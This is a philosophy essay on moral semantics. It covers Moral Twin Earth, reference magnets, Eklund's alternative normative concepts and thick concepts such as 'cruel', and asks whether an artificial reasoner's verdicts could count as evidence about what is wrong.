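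On *Moral Twin Earth*, people use "wrong" to make decisions and criticise one another just as we do, but a different property regulates their use of it. J. Robert G. Williams's *Normative Reference Magnets* (2018) describes two such societies. In Utilitas, people blame anyone who could have produced more pleasure and didn't. In Kantopia, they blame anyone who acts in a way he or she could not will as a general law. A visitor from Kantopia says it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save many others, and a citizen of Utilitas says it isn't. On Boyd's theory both could be right, as with "water". Horgan and Timmons expect us to feel that the two contradict each other, so one must be mistaken.

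Dogramaci, however, has no firm intuition about such cases, and he cites surveys suggesting that many people don't think rival moral communities really disagree. He also points out that people can disagree in more than one way. Two passengers who want to drive to different towns disagree about where to go, but neither has said anything false. The missionary and the islanders may disagree only in this way, about whom to honour. Such a disagreement would not help someone who wants a second witness, because a witness has to confirm or deny a claim. The stories therefore need support from a theory of how a word's role in someone's life could determine what the word is true of.

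### From blame to meaning

Williams offers such a theory, which he takes from David Lewis. It is the version of charity that makes thinkers as rational as possible. The correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes the most sense of what they do, given their experience.

"Making sense" has to mean more than consistency. Suppose someone has seen five hundred emeralds, all green, and concludes that all emeralds are *grue*, which means green if first observed before a certain future date and blue if first observed after it. If their starting assumptions are odd enough, they break no rule of logic or probability. Someone whose deepest wish is for a saucer of mud can also pursue it consistently. But neither person has a good reason for what they believe or want. Williams therefore holds that the correct interpretation makes the person as responsive as possible to good reasons.

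He applies this to Sally, who has learned that Harry cheated in his exams and voted tactically in an election. She thinks of acts using a mental word, W. She judges the cheating W and blames Harry for it, and she judges the tactical voting not W and doesn't blame him for that. The argument that W stands for wrongness runs as follows:

1. Sally's judgment that an act is W leads her directly to blame whoever did it, unless she thinks they had an excuse. Her judgment that an act is not W stops her from blaming them.
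2. The correct interpretation of Sally makes her as responsive to reasons as possible.
3. To do that, it must make the link between W and blame as reasonable as possible.
4. If W stands for wrongness, the link is reasonable. Someone who responds to reasons blames people for acts she judges wrong and unexcused, and doesn't blame them for acts she judges not wrong.
5. If W stands for anything else, the link is not reasonable.

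Therefore W stands for wrongness.

Step 5 rules out rival interpretations of W in two ways. W can't stand for *causing pain*, because the mere fact that someone caused pain, as dentists do, is no reason to blame them. It also can't stand for something narrower than wrongness, such as *deceiving people for one's own advantage*. An act that isn't deceitful may be wrong for another reason, such as cruelty, so learning that it wasn't deceitful is no reason to withhold blame.

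The argument includes no claim about which acts Sally applies W to. If the argument succeeds, the concept by itself settles none of the 20 moral questions in the earlier count, and premise 4 of the dilemma is only trivially true.

The argument assumes that wrongness exists, so error theorists will reject it. It also assumes that everyone has reason to blame wrongdoers, whatever their own aims, but Boyd and Peter Railton think that moral reasons depend on aims deeply rooted in human nature. Williams replies that a restricted version of his argument would still work for all thinkers who share the relevant aim. The restricted version is enough for Utilitas and Kantopia, but an artificial reasoner might well lack an aim rooted in human nature.

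### Sally and Suzy

Sally is also a utilitarian. She thinks an act is wrong if and only if it fails to produce as much pleasure as possible. Williams supposes that she is mistaken and that acts are wrong when they violate Kant's categorical imperative, the rule the Kantopians follow. An interpreter could make nearly all of Sally's moral beliefs true by taking W to mean *fails to maximize pleasure*. Williams thinks this would misinterpret her, because she came to utilitarianism responsibly, by considering many cases and discussing them with people she trusts. Her belief is false but reasonable, and she blames people for failing to maximize pleasure only because she has concluded that doing so is wrong.

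Suzy blames people in the same way, but she never reached any such conclusion. She infers "This act is W" directly from "This act doesn't maximize pleasure", as other people infer "He is unmarried" from "He is a bachelor", and no argument could persuade her to stop. The table compares the results for each of them under the two interpretations.

| | W means *wrong* | W means *fails to maximize pleasure* |
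|---|---|---|
| Sally's judgments | reasonable but often false | reasonable and true |
| Sally's blame | reasonable | unreasonable |
| Suzy's judgments | unreasonable | reasonable and true |
| Suzy's blame | reasonable | unreasonable |

Translating Sally's W as *wrong* makes some of her beliefs false but doesn't make her unreasonable, and this version of charity puts reasonableness first. For Suzy, each translation makes something she does unreasonable, and Williams sees no principle for choosing between them. He concludes that step 3 fails for her and that it is indeterminate whether she is thinking about wrongness.

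So how a thinker reaches its verdicts matters, as well as what it does with them. Williams thinks this is a small concession because people like Suzy are very strange, but Dogramaci thinks they are very common. He notes that Jeremy Bentham held that utilitarianism was true by definition. A meat-eater who looks at a pork chop and thinks it is fine to eat doesn't consult a background theory first, and few people who condemn gay sex have weighed the evidence and consulted trusted friends as Sally did. The people of Utilitas needn't have done so either, since neither Horgan and Timmons nor Williams said how those people reached their views. If most moral judgment is like Suzy's, the theory doesn't show that the two planets disagree.

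Dogramaci also doubts that someone like Sally is possible. On some views of moral evidence, a false moral belief goes against the evidence however carefully a person has thought. If so, Sally's judgments are as unreasonable as Suzy's, and her case is just as indeterminate.

His pork chop example is less convincing. Suzy differs from Sally in more than speed, because Williams describes Suzy's inference as one that nothing could defeat. Dogramaci omits this detail because he thinks no inference is immune to defeat. But most people who eat pork without thinking about it can follow an argument that it is wrong, and some change their minds. They treat it as an open question whether the acts they approve of are really permissible, which Suzy never does. A habit of quick judgment therefore doesn't make someone like Suzy, though a person who could not take such an argument seriously would come close.

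Williams also considers the much stranger case of Sarpek the Klingon, whose morality consists of preserving honour and eliminating impurity. Sarpek blames Theresa for being kind, and any agreement between his moral judgments and ours is accidental. If his upbringing and experience were so misleading that he is reasonable both in judging her kindness wrong and in blaming her, he shares our concept of wrongness. Williams argues that he also shares it if his judgment is reasonable but his blame is not. But if depraved moral judgments are unreasonable no matter how someone came to hold them, Sarpek's case may be like Suzy's. This makes the first middle way less permissive than it looked. If a reasoner has no good excuse for its alien verdicts, it may be indeterminate whether they are verdicts about wrongness.

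### Decisions and magnets

Ralph Wedgwood developed a similar account in 2001, using decisions instead of blame. According to Williams, Wedgwood's first suggestion is that someone who judges an act wrong goes on to judge that it would be better, all things considered, not to do it. The word "wrong" then stands for whatever makes that step correct. Williams thinks his own argument would also work if the word were identified by this role. One community could then use its word mainly to blame and another mainly to decide, and both words could still stand for wrongness.

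Wedgwood's role would be easier for an artificial reasoner to have, since it requires preferences between acts but no emotions. But it may be too undemanding to identify a moral concept. A chess program rejects the moves it scores as blunders after weighing everything it takes into account, and nobody thinks it finds them immoral. A word that is only used to guide decisions could mean *unwise* or *inefficient*. Blame does more to distinguish moral wrongness from these.

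Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) give the world a larger role in determining what moral words refer to. Lewis had suggested that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world. *Green* is more natural than *grue*. If a word's use fits several properties about equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. Philosophers call such properties *reference magnets*. Dunaway and McPherson argue that the basic properties of any serious science are highly natural, and that moral theory is such a science. The words of both Utilitas and Kantopia would then refer to wrongness, even though one planet applies its word to many acts that aren't wrong.

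Williams objects that properties other than wrongness can be magnets too. A community of egoists might blame people for failing to serve their own interests. Self-interest may be a basic property in economics, and so just as natural as wrongness. It also fits the egoists' use of the word they blame people with far better than wrongness does, so the word would stand for *contrary to self-interest*, and they would not disagree with us about morality. Likewise, if economics or engineering has a basic property of waste, the reasoner's word "vek" could stand for that, even if the reasoner blamed people for everything it called vek.

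### The same role with a different extension

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) asks what would follow if a word's normative role didn't fix what the word is true of. Eklund uses the name *Alternative* for the hypothesis that a community could have a concept with the same normative role as one of ours but a different extension. McPherson's review of the book illustrates this with a man called Bad Guy, who does terrible things. When we tell him that he ought not to have done them, he replies that he did what he *ought\** to have done, using his own community's concept, and he is right. He can also truly criticise us for failing to do what we *ought\** to do, and can answer every criticism we make in our terms with a true one in his.

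Citing good reasons to follow *ought* rather than *ought\** may not settle which to follow. Eklund (2026) points out in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* that Bad Guy's community may have its own concept of a reason\*, and there may be excellent reasons\* to follow *ought\**. McPherson calls this the *alarming symmetry*. We seem able to compare the two sets of concepts only by using one of them.

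Evers and Streumer describe an anti-moralist who condemns people for preventing a recreational slaughter. If a concept's role in action fixes its reference, the anti-moralist is condemning the rescuers as wrong, and is badly mistaken. If Alternative is true, the anti-moralist may instead have a rival concept that does apply to the rescuers, and we could argue with the anti-moralist about a rescue without contradicting each other.

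An artificial reasoner could mislead someone consulting it if it blames, decides and criticises just as we do but reports on wrongness*, a different property from wrongness. If it condemned eating animals, we would mistakenly take this as support for the claim that eating animals is wrong. This would be harder to detect than the case of "vek" and *wasteful*, because everything the reasoner did with its verdicts would suggest that we had understood it.

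Eklund mentions two reasons for taking the possibility seriously. First, on leading theories of reference, what a word refers to depends largely on things other than its role, such as causes in Boyd's theory or ordinary moral beliefs in Frank Jackson's. Second, it is mysterious how a word's power to guide action could pick out one set of acts. Williams's derivation is meant to explain this, but it uses the concept of a reason. A philosopher in Bad Guy's community could write out the same five steps with reasons* in place of reasons and conclude that Sally's W stands for wrongness*. Williams could answer that meaning depends on reasons and not on reasons*, but he would then need to explain why.

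Eklund thinks a similar problem remains even if the role does fix the reference. A community might guide its life by concepts that don't correspond one to one with ours. It might have no concept with the role of *wrong*, but several that together lead its members to act very differently from us. It would not count as having an Alternative to any one of our concepts, but we could still wonder whether to live by its system or our own. An artificial reasoner that formed its concepts alone could easily be in this position, and it would then have no word that we could translate as "wrong".

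### What a fixed reference would be good for

Eklund is mainly interested in what he calls *ardent realism*, the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. An ardent realist can't be content with the symmetry between *ought* and *ought\**. Eklund thinks the most promising way to avoid this symmetry is to rule out Alternative by showing that a concept's role fixes its reference.

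McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that this escape wouldn't give ardent realists what they want. He draws an analogy with the word "and", whose role in reasoning is to let us infer "P and Q" from P and Q separately, and either one from "P and Q". This role probably leaves only one thing "and" could mean, but it doesn't show that reality favours using the word. We could invent a word that behaves like "and" until a certain date and like "or" afterwards. Its role would fix its meaning just as firmly, and reality surely doesn't favour using that word.

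This is a good objection to Eklund's strategy, but it isn't a problem for someone who wants a second witness. They want to know whether eating animals is wrong, not whether reality favours the concept of wrongness, so it is enough that the reasoner's word and their word "wrong" are true of the same acts.

Eklund argues that expressivism offers no solution to this problem that other views lack. *Expressivists* hold that a moral judgment doesn't represent the world, and that a moral sentence gets its meaning from the attitude it expresses, such as disapproval. On this view, the missionary and the islanders clash simply because one praises what the other doesn't. Eklund's example is Hare, whose view resembles expressivism. Hare tried to derive a version of consequentialism, the theory that acts are right or wrong according to their results, from features he thought all moral judgments share: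 they prescribe conduct, apply to everyone in the same situation, and override other considerations. Even if the derivation succeeds, it covers only judgments with those features. Someone could still ask what is so special about making moral judgments instead of some moral* alternative.

Another suggestion is that our concepts are better than the alternatives because the properties they stand for are more natural. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, objects with an example from Eklund. Two communities have different concepts of *tasty*, and one community's concept happens to match a chemical element that its members like in their food. That makes its property more natural, but it doesn't give the community better taste. If someone replies that "natural" is a word of approval, the other community can claim that its own properties are natural*. Clarke-Doane credits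 this point to Shamik Dasgupta's "Realism and the Absence of Value" (2018). If every attempt to single out one set of ethical concepts fails in this way, all such sets are on a par.

### Knowing what is wrong and deciding what to do

Timothy Williamson's book *Good as Usual* (2025) argues that moral language often expresses truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that we know many of them. He accepts that two communities could use "good" for different properties and both speak the truth. Clarke-Doane agrees with all of this but doubts that it matters much in practice.

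Clarke-Doane imagines someone who knows that they ought to kill one person to save five, and also knows that they ought-Twin not to, where *ought-Twin* is the concept people use on Moral Twin Earth. This person knows all the facts and still has to decide whether to kill. Pointing out that they ought to follow *ought* doesn't help, because they also ought-Twin to follow *ought-Twin*. Learning that everyone's word "ought" stands for the same property wouldn't help either. He says that even an omniscient expert on meaning could not settle the question by telling us what our words pick out.

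One could reply that there is no further question, because anyone who knows what they ought to do has already settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it describes a fact, there is also a fact about what is settled-Twin. If it expresses a commitment or an intention, then knowledge doesn't end the deliberation. He thinks the only philosophers who avoid the difficulty are those who equate judging that one ought to do something with deciding to do it.

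If he is right, a perfectly reliable reasoner could tell someone that eating pork is wrong, and they would still have to decide whether to eat it. The same would be true if a perfectly reliable friend told them, so the problem concerns what moral knowledge is for and would arise even if no artificial reasoner existed.

Clarke-Doane adds that moral knowledge may not be necessary for deciding. A passer-by deciding whether to help a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and that help would save him, but not that helping would be good. This makes premise 3 of the dilemma a little less discouraging. A reasoner with no moral concepts could discover something about the minds of pigs that changed what people decided to eat, though it would not have answered the question they asked.

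### What the reasoner would have to do with "vek"

*Wasteful* was the best translation of "vek" in the translator's table when judged by charity about truth. But suppose that the reasoner refuses to cooperate with people who overfill kettles and gets on well with torturers. If a concept's role in action determines which concept it is, "vek" may mean *wrong*, in which case the reasoner has the horrifying morality that the translator tried not to attribute to it.

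She would first have to establish that it blames anyone. Its refusal to cooperate wouldn't show this, since people avoid leaky boats without blaming them. Williams's account of the role suggests a test, because blame responds to excuses. If a man overfills the kettle because someone wrongly told him six guests were coming, blame should lapse, even though the water is still wasted. A reasoner that only wanted to protect its resources would have little reason to distinguish the misled man from a careless one, except to predict what each would do next. So she should look for cases where both men are equally likely to waste water again, and see whether the reasoner still treats them differently.

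She would then need to know whether the reasoner is more like Sally or Suzy. If it has considered other views about which acts are vek, and sometimes changes its mind in response to a new argument, waste may be its theory of what makes acts wrong. If it goes straight from waste to "vek" and nothing could persuade it otherwise, there may be no fact about which translation is right. The ten acts in the table can't distinguish these cases, because both kinds of reasoner would sort them the same way.

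If the reasoner passes both tests, the people who asked can tell from the role of "vek" that it judged eating pigs wrong when it called the slaughter of the pig vek. But they shouldn't give that verdict much weight as evidence. In the table, the reasoner condemned two of the five acts that English speakers call wrong and three of the five that they don't. If those English speakers are right and the ten acts are typical, the reasoner says "vek" with probability 0.4 when an act is wrong and 0.6 when it isn't. Someone who was 50% confident that eating pigs is wrong should then lower that to 40% on hearing that the reasoner condemns it.

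### A reasoner that only answers

In the original thought experiment, the reasoner only sorts acts. It never has to choose one, and nobody has seen it blame anyone. Many people would want an artificial adviser to be like this, answering questions and leaving the decisions to humans. But it is doubtful whether the word such a system uses to sort acts could have the role in action that identifies a thin concept.

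The case against is that a system can apply a word without the word playing the role that identifies a thin concept. For Williams, that role is a pattern of causes and effects in a thinker's mind, in which judging that an act is W makes the thinker blame someone. For Wedgwood, the judgment changes what the thinker prefers to do. A system that only attaches "vek" to some descriptions shows neither pattern, because the word affects nothing but the system's output, and even a smoke alarm's beep has effects of that kind.

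The people who consult the reasoner could supply the missing part by blaming whoever it calls vek and avoiding vek acts themselves. But they could do the same with a coin, and that would not give the coin a concept of wrongness. They would also have to assume that "vek" means *wrong* before they had any reason to treat the reasoner's verdicts this way, when the role was supposed to be their evidence for that meaning.

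The case in favour is that answering questions can include much of what the role involves. Eklund defines normative role broadly, as whatever distinguishes the use of normative words from the use of other words. An adviser asked which of several acts to do might always recommend against the vek ones. It might also say that people who do vek things owe an apology, and withdraw this on learning that they had an excuse. A paralysed judge who can only dictate opinions still means by "guilty" what she always meant. People also judge acts wrong without feeling anything, as when someone reads about a twelfth-century theft and calls it wrong without much blame for the thief.

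However, the judge and the reader have blamed people and made choices on other occasions, and would do so again, whereas an adviser that has only answered questions has no such history. The recommendations and the talk of apologies are better evidence, but they show only that the verdicts play a role in what the system says. A language model that learned these connections from human writing could produce all of them whether or not it blames anyone. If it also refuses to help with a task because it judges the task wrong, its verdict affects what it does, which comes closer to Wedgwood's role.

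How much of this is enough depends on what belongs to the role, and McPherson complains that Eklund never gives a rich description of it. Williams's thesis is that a concept with the role stands for wrongness, which leaves open whether a concept without the role could too. A language model that never blames anyone might still mean *wrong* by "wrong" because it borrowed the word from people who do blame others.

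The vek reasoner borrowed nothing, so it has no such alternative. If it only sorts acts, a translator has no more reason to render its verdicts as *wrong* than as *wasteful* or *impossible to undo*. To make its verdicts intelligible in this way, people would have to let it advise, criticise and perhaps act on its conclusions before they knew whether they could trust its judgment.

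## Deriving thick judgments from thin ones

People who object to pig farms usually call them cruel as well as wrong. A reasoner that shares only thin concepts with humans lacks the concept *cruel*, but it might be able to construct it by combining *bad* and *wrong* with descriptive concepts such as *suffering* and *intention*. It could then judge which acts are cruel without relying on human verdicts about cruelty. This second middle way works only if *cruel* is a combination of such concepts.

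### Building "cruel"

Many philosophers have thought that all thick concepts are combinations of this kind. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, defend the view and point out that it attracted people who disagreed about most of metaethics, including G. E. Moore, who took moral judgments to be beliefs, and R. M. Hare, who didn't. In its simplest form, it leads to definitions like this one:

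An act is cruel if and only if it causes suffering and is bad because it causes suffering.

The word "because" excludes acts that are bad for some other reason. A burglar who strains his back carrying a safe has done something bad that causes suffering, but his backache isn't what makes the burglary bad.

An army surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic amputates a soldier's leg to save his life. If "bad" means *bad in some respect*, the definition wrongly makes the operation cruel because of the pain. "Bad" would have to mean *bad on the whole*. But a driver who looks at his phone and knocks down a cyclist has done something bad on the whole because of the suffering it causes, and people would call that careless, not cruel. The definition leaves out the agent's attitude. Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* quotes a dictionary entry for "cruel" that mentions being indifferent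 to another's pain or taking pleasure in it, and the driver may be horrified.

Deserved punishment causes a similar problem. A judge sends a violent robber to prison for five years, and the robber suffers there. People who think that prisons do more harm than good may consider the sentence bad overall, largely because of the suffering. The definition commits them to calling the sentence cruel, but many of them would say only that the judge followed a misguided policy.

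Elstein and Hurka have a more complex pattern for such words. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they suggest that a courageous act is one in which someone accepts a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and which is good for this reason. The word "goods" puts a second evaluation inside the description. Nobody can tell whether an act is courageous without first deciding whether its aim was worth the risk. The same pattern gives a better definition of "cruel":

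An act is cruel if and only if

1. the agent knowingly makes someone suffer, and is indifferent to the suffering or enjoys it;
2. the suffering is undeserved and outweighs any good it does; and
3. the act is wrong for these reasons, as any act like it would be.

The definition now doesn't count the surgeon, the driver or the judge as cruel, but does count someone who sets fire to a cat for fun. It still isn't right, because it excludes an inquisitor who weeps as he tortures a heretic, sincerely believing he is saving her soul. He is neither indifferent nor enjoying himself, but most people would call the torture cruel. *Deserve* may not be a thin concept either, so the reasoner might need more than it started with. Philosophers who favour such definitions usually offer them to illustrate how description and evaluation could combine, and don't insist on the details.

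With a definition of this kind, the reasoner could work out for itself whether a pig farm is cruel. It would have to find out how much the pigs suffer and what the farmer knows and feels, then decide whether the pleasure of eating pork justifies the suffering. People disagree about that, and the reasoner can't get the answer from the definition.

### The outsider

The best-known objection to such definitions comes from John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Philosophers call it the *disentangling argument*, because it is meant to show that nobody can disentangle the description in a thick concept from the evaluation. It concerns an outsider who doesn't share a community's values and makes no attempt to understand them:

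1. If a thick concept were a description with an evaluation added, and the description alone fixed which things the concept is true of, an outsider could learn to apply the community's word to new cases by learning the description.
2. No outsider could do this.

Therefore thick concepts are not descriptions with evaluations added.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with "chaste". An anthropologist who didn't know why anyone cared about sexual restraint could memorise which acts the locals called chaste, but would probably misclassify a new one. Bernard Williams thought that anthropologists need not share the local values, but must at least imagine holding them. Hare denied the second premise because he thought an outsider could notice how new cases resemble old ones and extend the word on that basis.

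Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, accepts the second premise but shows that the argument defeats only definitions that pick out exactly the cruel acts by description alone and then add that those acts are bad. The argument does not rule out definitions in which evaluation helps determine which acts count as cruel.

Elstein and Hurka define a selfish act, in one sense of the word, as one that is wrong because of some feature that concerns putting one's own happiness before other people's. The definition doesn't specify which feature. Suppose someone takes 10 units of happiness for herself when she could have given 11 to others. A strict impartialist will call this selfish. Someone who thinks people may favour themselves a little won't, but will call it selfish to take 10 when others could have had 1,000. An outsider who knew only that the word had something to do with putting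 oneself first could not tell where a given community drew the line.

Simon Blackburn gives the example of people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They don't sneer at Luciano Pavarotti, because they admire him so much in other ways. Knowing who is fat is therefore not enough to predict whom they will sneer at, even though the word combines only a description and an attitude.

The longer definition of "cruel" also survives, because its second condition requires a judgment about what is good. The proposed reasoner can make such judgments because it has the concepts *bad* and *wrong*, unlike the outsider McDowell described.

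### What cruel acts have in common

Roberts argues that McDowell's own point was different and applied to evaluation in general. Most philosophers accept that moral features *supervene* on others, meaning that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. McDowell argued that it doesn't follow that all cruel acts share some feature we could describe without moral language. However many cruel acts we list, there may be no non-evaluative way of grouping just those acts together. If there is none, the concept of cruelty is *shapeless*.

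Roberts illustrates the idea with the example of tact. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. It can even be tactful to rudely interrupt somebody who is about to make an embarrassing mistake. People can be cruel in equally varied ways, such as by shouting, saying nothing, or giving a pair of running shoes to a man who has just lost his leg.

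Elstein and Hurka have a good answer to the objection that *cruel* is too shapeless to construct. McDowell's point about shapelessness applies to *bad* as much as to *cruel*. If no description unites all bad things, and *cruel* contains *bad*, we should expect *cruel* to be just as hard to capture in a description. The reasoner would have to judge each case on its merits instead of following a checklist, but it already has to do this with *bad*.

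Ruling out the construction requires the stronger claim that the evaluation in *cruel* isn't badness at all. Roberts thinks philosophers who hold that thick concepts have no parts are committed to this. On their view, calling an act tactful evaluates it directly, and whether the tact was good is a further question that depends on the case. In *Thick Evaluation* (2017), Kirchin similarly holds that thick concepts are as purely evaluative as thin ones and differ only in being more specific, and that people can use them without approving or disapproving of anything. If this is right, the reasoner can't construct *cruel* from *bad* and *suffering*.

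Roberts aims to make this view clear and doesn't claim to prove it. She says there is no knockdown argument for or against shapelessness.

### Learning from a limited number of cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make the most influential case against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with how ordinary facts change our moral verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we no longer think so. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we think it was wrong after all.

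They argue that there must be a pattern in how descriptions lead to verdicts, because people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Two children who have heard different adults call various acts cruel might each judge ten new acts. If nothing connected the new acts to the old ones, the children could only guess, and they would agree on all ten with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Children agree far more often than that, so they must have learned something that connects the new acts to the old ones.

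A defender of shapelessness can accept this and say that what they picked up on is cruelty. Roberts says that a shapeless concept still has an evaluative shape, because all tactful acts are alike in being tactful. Jackson and his colleagues would ask how a child detects cruelty except through facts about who did what to whom. Tsu (2013) says in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that Jackson and his colleagues also rely on the principle that a word applies to things because of what those things are like, so things that share a word should resemble one another in some way. Tsu finds no compelling argument against shapelessness here.

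Tsu's conclusion seems right, since a word can apply to each thing because of what that thing is like, even if it applies to different things for different reasons. Roberts mentions that "animal" may have no shape at a more basic level of description. Someone who could describe only the positions of atoms might never find what a jellyfish and a horse have in common, but biologists can, using biological concepts. Similarly, the children may notice a resemblance between cruel acts only because they can already see things as bad.

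The dispute affects what the reasoner would gain by learning the word *cruel*. If cruel acts share a feature that can be described without moral language, even a reasoner without *bad* could learn to predict what humans call cruel. Its predictions would then describe human usage, just as the reader's predictions about which heaps the Pebblesorters call correct describe theirs. If only a thinker who makes evaluations can see what cruel acts have in common, the reasoner has to rely on its own evaluations, and what it calls cruel will partly reflect its own view of what is bad.

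### What language models add

Language models constantly apply thick words to situations nobody has written about. The ETHICS test cases, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, provide an early measurement of this. One part gives a model a short description of someone's conduct and five words for character traits, only one of which fits. The model scores a point only if it judges all five correctly, which guessing would achieve about 8% of the time. After training on human answers to other cases, the best model tested scored 64% on ordinary cases and 38% on a set the team had filtered to be harder. That model is now very old, and some of the words weren't moral ones, but it did extend many of them to new cases.

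If a trained model agreed with competent speakers about every case of cruelty, its numerical calculation would amount to a rule for applying "cruel" that contains no moral words. This appears to support Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

But the model isn't an outsider in McDowell's sense. It was trained on millions of passages condemning cruelty and explaining what is bad about it. The descriptions it sorts may also contain evaluations, since a writer who thinks an act cruel is likely to say that the victim was "tormented". McDowell allowed that people could coin a non-evaluative word for the same acts, but thought it might be impossible to learn without first mastering the evaluative one. The rule encoded in a model's billions of parameters could be the equivalent of such a word. Defenders of shapelessness would add that a rule so complicated may only list the cruel acts without identifying anything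 they share.

A fair test of the second premise would need a model trained on text that describes pain, intentions and their causes but contains no evaluations. The testers would show it a few dozen acts that people call cruel and a few dozen that they don't, then see how it sorted new ones. No one seems to have run such a test, because evaluations are hard to remove from text.

### Whether "cruel" means something bad

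Väyrynen challenges an assumption that both sides usually make, that thick words have an evaluation in their meaning. A common argument for it is that a thick word's description never settles exactly where the word applies, so an evaluation must. He replies that ordinary descriptive words leave the same gap. A sum that is generous from a pauper would not be generous from a millionaire, but a woman who is tall among ballerinas may likewise not be tall among basketball players, and nobody concludes that "tall" is a moral word.

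Some words also combine several scales. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, someone has pain at level 2 for eight hours on Monday and at level 7 for two hours on Tuesday. Multiplying level by hours gives 16 for Monday and 14 for Tuesday, so Monday was more painful. If the worst moment matters most, Tuesday was more painful. The meaning of "painful" doesn't determine how to weigh intensity against duration, and the appropriate weighting varies between conversations. "Cruel" may work like this too, since an act's cruelty seems to depend on how much the victim suffers, for how long, and how the agent feels about it.

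People often use moral opinions to fill such gaps, but Väyrynen argues that they don't have to. Psychologists can set a standard of selfishness for an experiment without deciding what is wrong. The impartialist and her opponent could agree that taking 10 units of happiness for oneself instead of giving 11 to others is selfish, and disagree only about whether that much selfishness is permissible. Väyrynen also describes someone who recommends responding to terrorism with "focused brutality". The speaker may be badly mistaken, but he doesn't seem to contradict himself, as he would if "brutal" meant something bad. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues that general facts about language can explain shapelessness as well.

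If Väyrynen is right about "cruel", the reasoner could learn the word without using *bad* at all. But then its judgment that pig farms are cruel would not be a moral verdict until it added that they are bad because they are cruel.

Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested what ordinary speakers think thick words convey. Philosophers had previously relied on their own intuitions about what sounds contradictory, as Willemsen explains in the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. She and Reuter used a standard linguistic test, in which a speaker says something and then takes back part of what it seemed to convey. "Some of the guests have left, in fact all of them have" sounds fine, so "some" only suggests *not all*. "He is a bachelor, but he is married" sounds contradictory, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. For a thick word, the sentence would be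 "What he did was cruel, but I don't mean anything negative by that."

In the first experiment, reported in *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (Willemsen and Reuter 2020), people found it hard to cancel the evaluation in negative words such as "cruel" and easier to cancel it in positive ones such as "honest". *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter 2021) compared thick words with words whose meaning plainly includes the cancelled information. The evaluations in thick words were only slightly easier to cancel, though this again depended on whether the word was positive or negative.

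These results favour the view that a negative evaluation is part of the meaning of "cruel", and count against treating all thick words alike. They don't refute Väyrynen, who warns that speakers can't always distinguish what a word means from what people normally use it to convey. A sentence that praises brutality may sound contradictory only because people rarely say such things. It is also unclear why positive and negative words should differ in whether evaluation is part of their meaning. The difference in the results could instead reflect how seriously people take criticism.

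In another study of large collections of text, *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen suggest that "truly" and "really" often emphasise the evaluative side of an adjective, so people have more reason to say "truly courageous" than "truly narrow". The method separates thick and thin adjectives from descriptive ones and from words such as "sunny" that merely have pleasant associations. A reasoner with access to human writing could therefore learn that "cruel" is evaluative before learning which acts people consider cruel.

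### Three things the reasoner might have to do

A girl has raised a pig. Her uncle promises her he won't have it killed, but a month later he sells it to a slaughterhouse. He says her father consented.

The reasoner needs the human concept of cruelty to answer "Was it cruel?" Someone has to give it a definition, or enough examples to learn from, and some idea of how much suffering and indifference people take the word to require. It doesn't need to know what anybody thinks about the uncle. If the definition of *cruel* includes an evaluation, as the longer one does, the reasoner can also disagree with the people who taught it the word, because it may value what the uncle gained less than they do.

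The reasoner needs no new moral concept to answer "Was it wrong?", but it has to understand the story, which contains the words "promise" and "consent". Some of what it needs is ordinary information about human life. It can learn what the uncle said, that he meant the girl to rely on it, and that she stopped looking for another home for the pig. It can then decide for itself whether he was bound to keep the pig alive.

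"Consent" is harder to separate from a verdict. Suppose the father was watching television and shrugged when the uncle mentioned selling the pig. Whether that was consent depends on how much a person must understand, and how clearly he must agree, before others may act on his agreement. These are partly moral questions, so a person who tells the reasoner that the father consented has already settled part of what it was supposed to judge. Samuel Scheffler lists *consent*, with *rights* and *autonomy*, among concepts that are hard to classify as either thick or thin.

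The same thing happens when people describe killing. Calling a killing a murder already condemns it. In the argument about meat, "humane slaughter" suggests that the killing is acceptable, and "animal murder" suggests that it isn't. The people asking can reduce this influence by reporting what everyone said, did, knew and felt, without words that classify it morally. They will still influence the answer by choosing which facts to report, but they could let the reasoner ask for more. It might ask about things that nobody had thought relevant, such as whether the pig recognised the girl.

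The reasoner might also form thick concepts of its own. It could notice that some acts leave a creature unable to expect anything to improve, think them bad for that reason, and call them "nerl". It would need facts about animals and its own concept of badness, but no moral teaching from humans about such acts. If that definition fully captures "nerl", people could learn the word quickly. They might find that it expresses an objection to factory farming that they had felt but never put into words. But if thick concepts can't be broken into parts, the definition would give people only a rough idea of the word, and they would have to learn the rest by coming to see what the reasoner saw in the cases.

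### Whether thin concepts come first

So far the reasoner has started with *bad* and *wrong* and worked towards *cruel*. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way round. Bernard Williams imagined a *hyper-traditional* society, whose members all live the same way and never question it. They have thick concepts and can use them to say true things, but they have no word for *good*. Williams thought people arrive at thin concepts only when they step back and ask whether their practices are good. If a member of this society described an act with an approving local word, an outsider who denied that the act was good would not be contradicting them.

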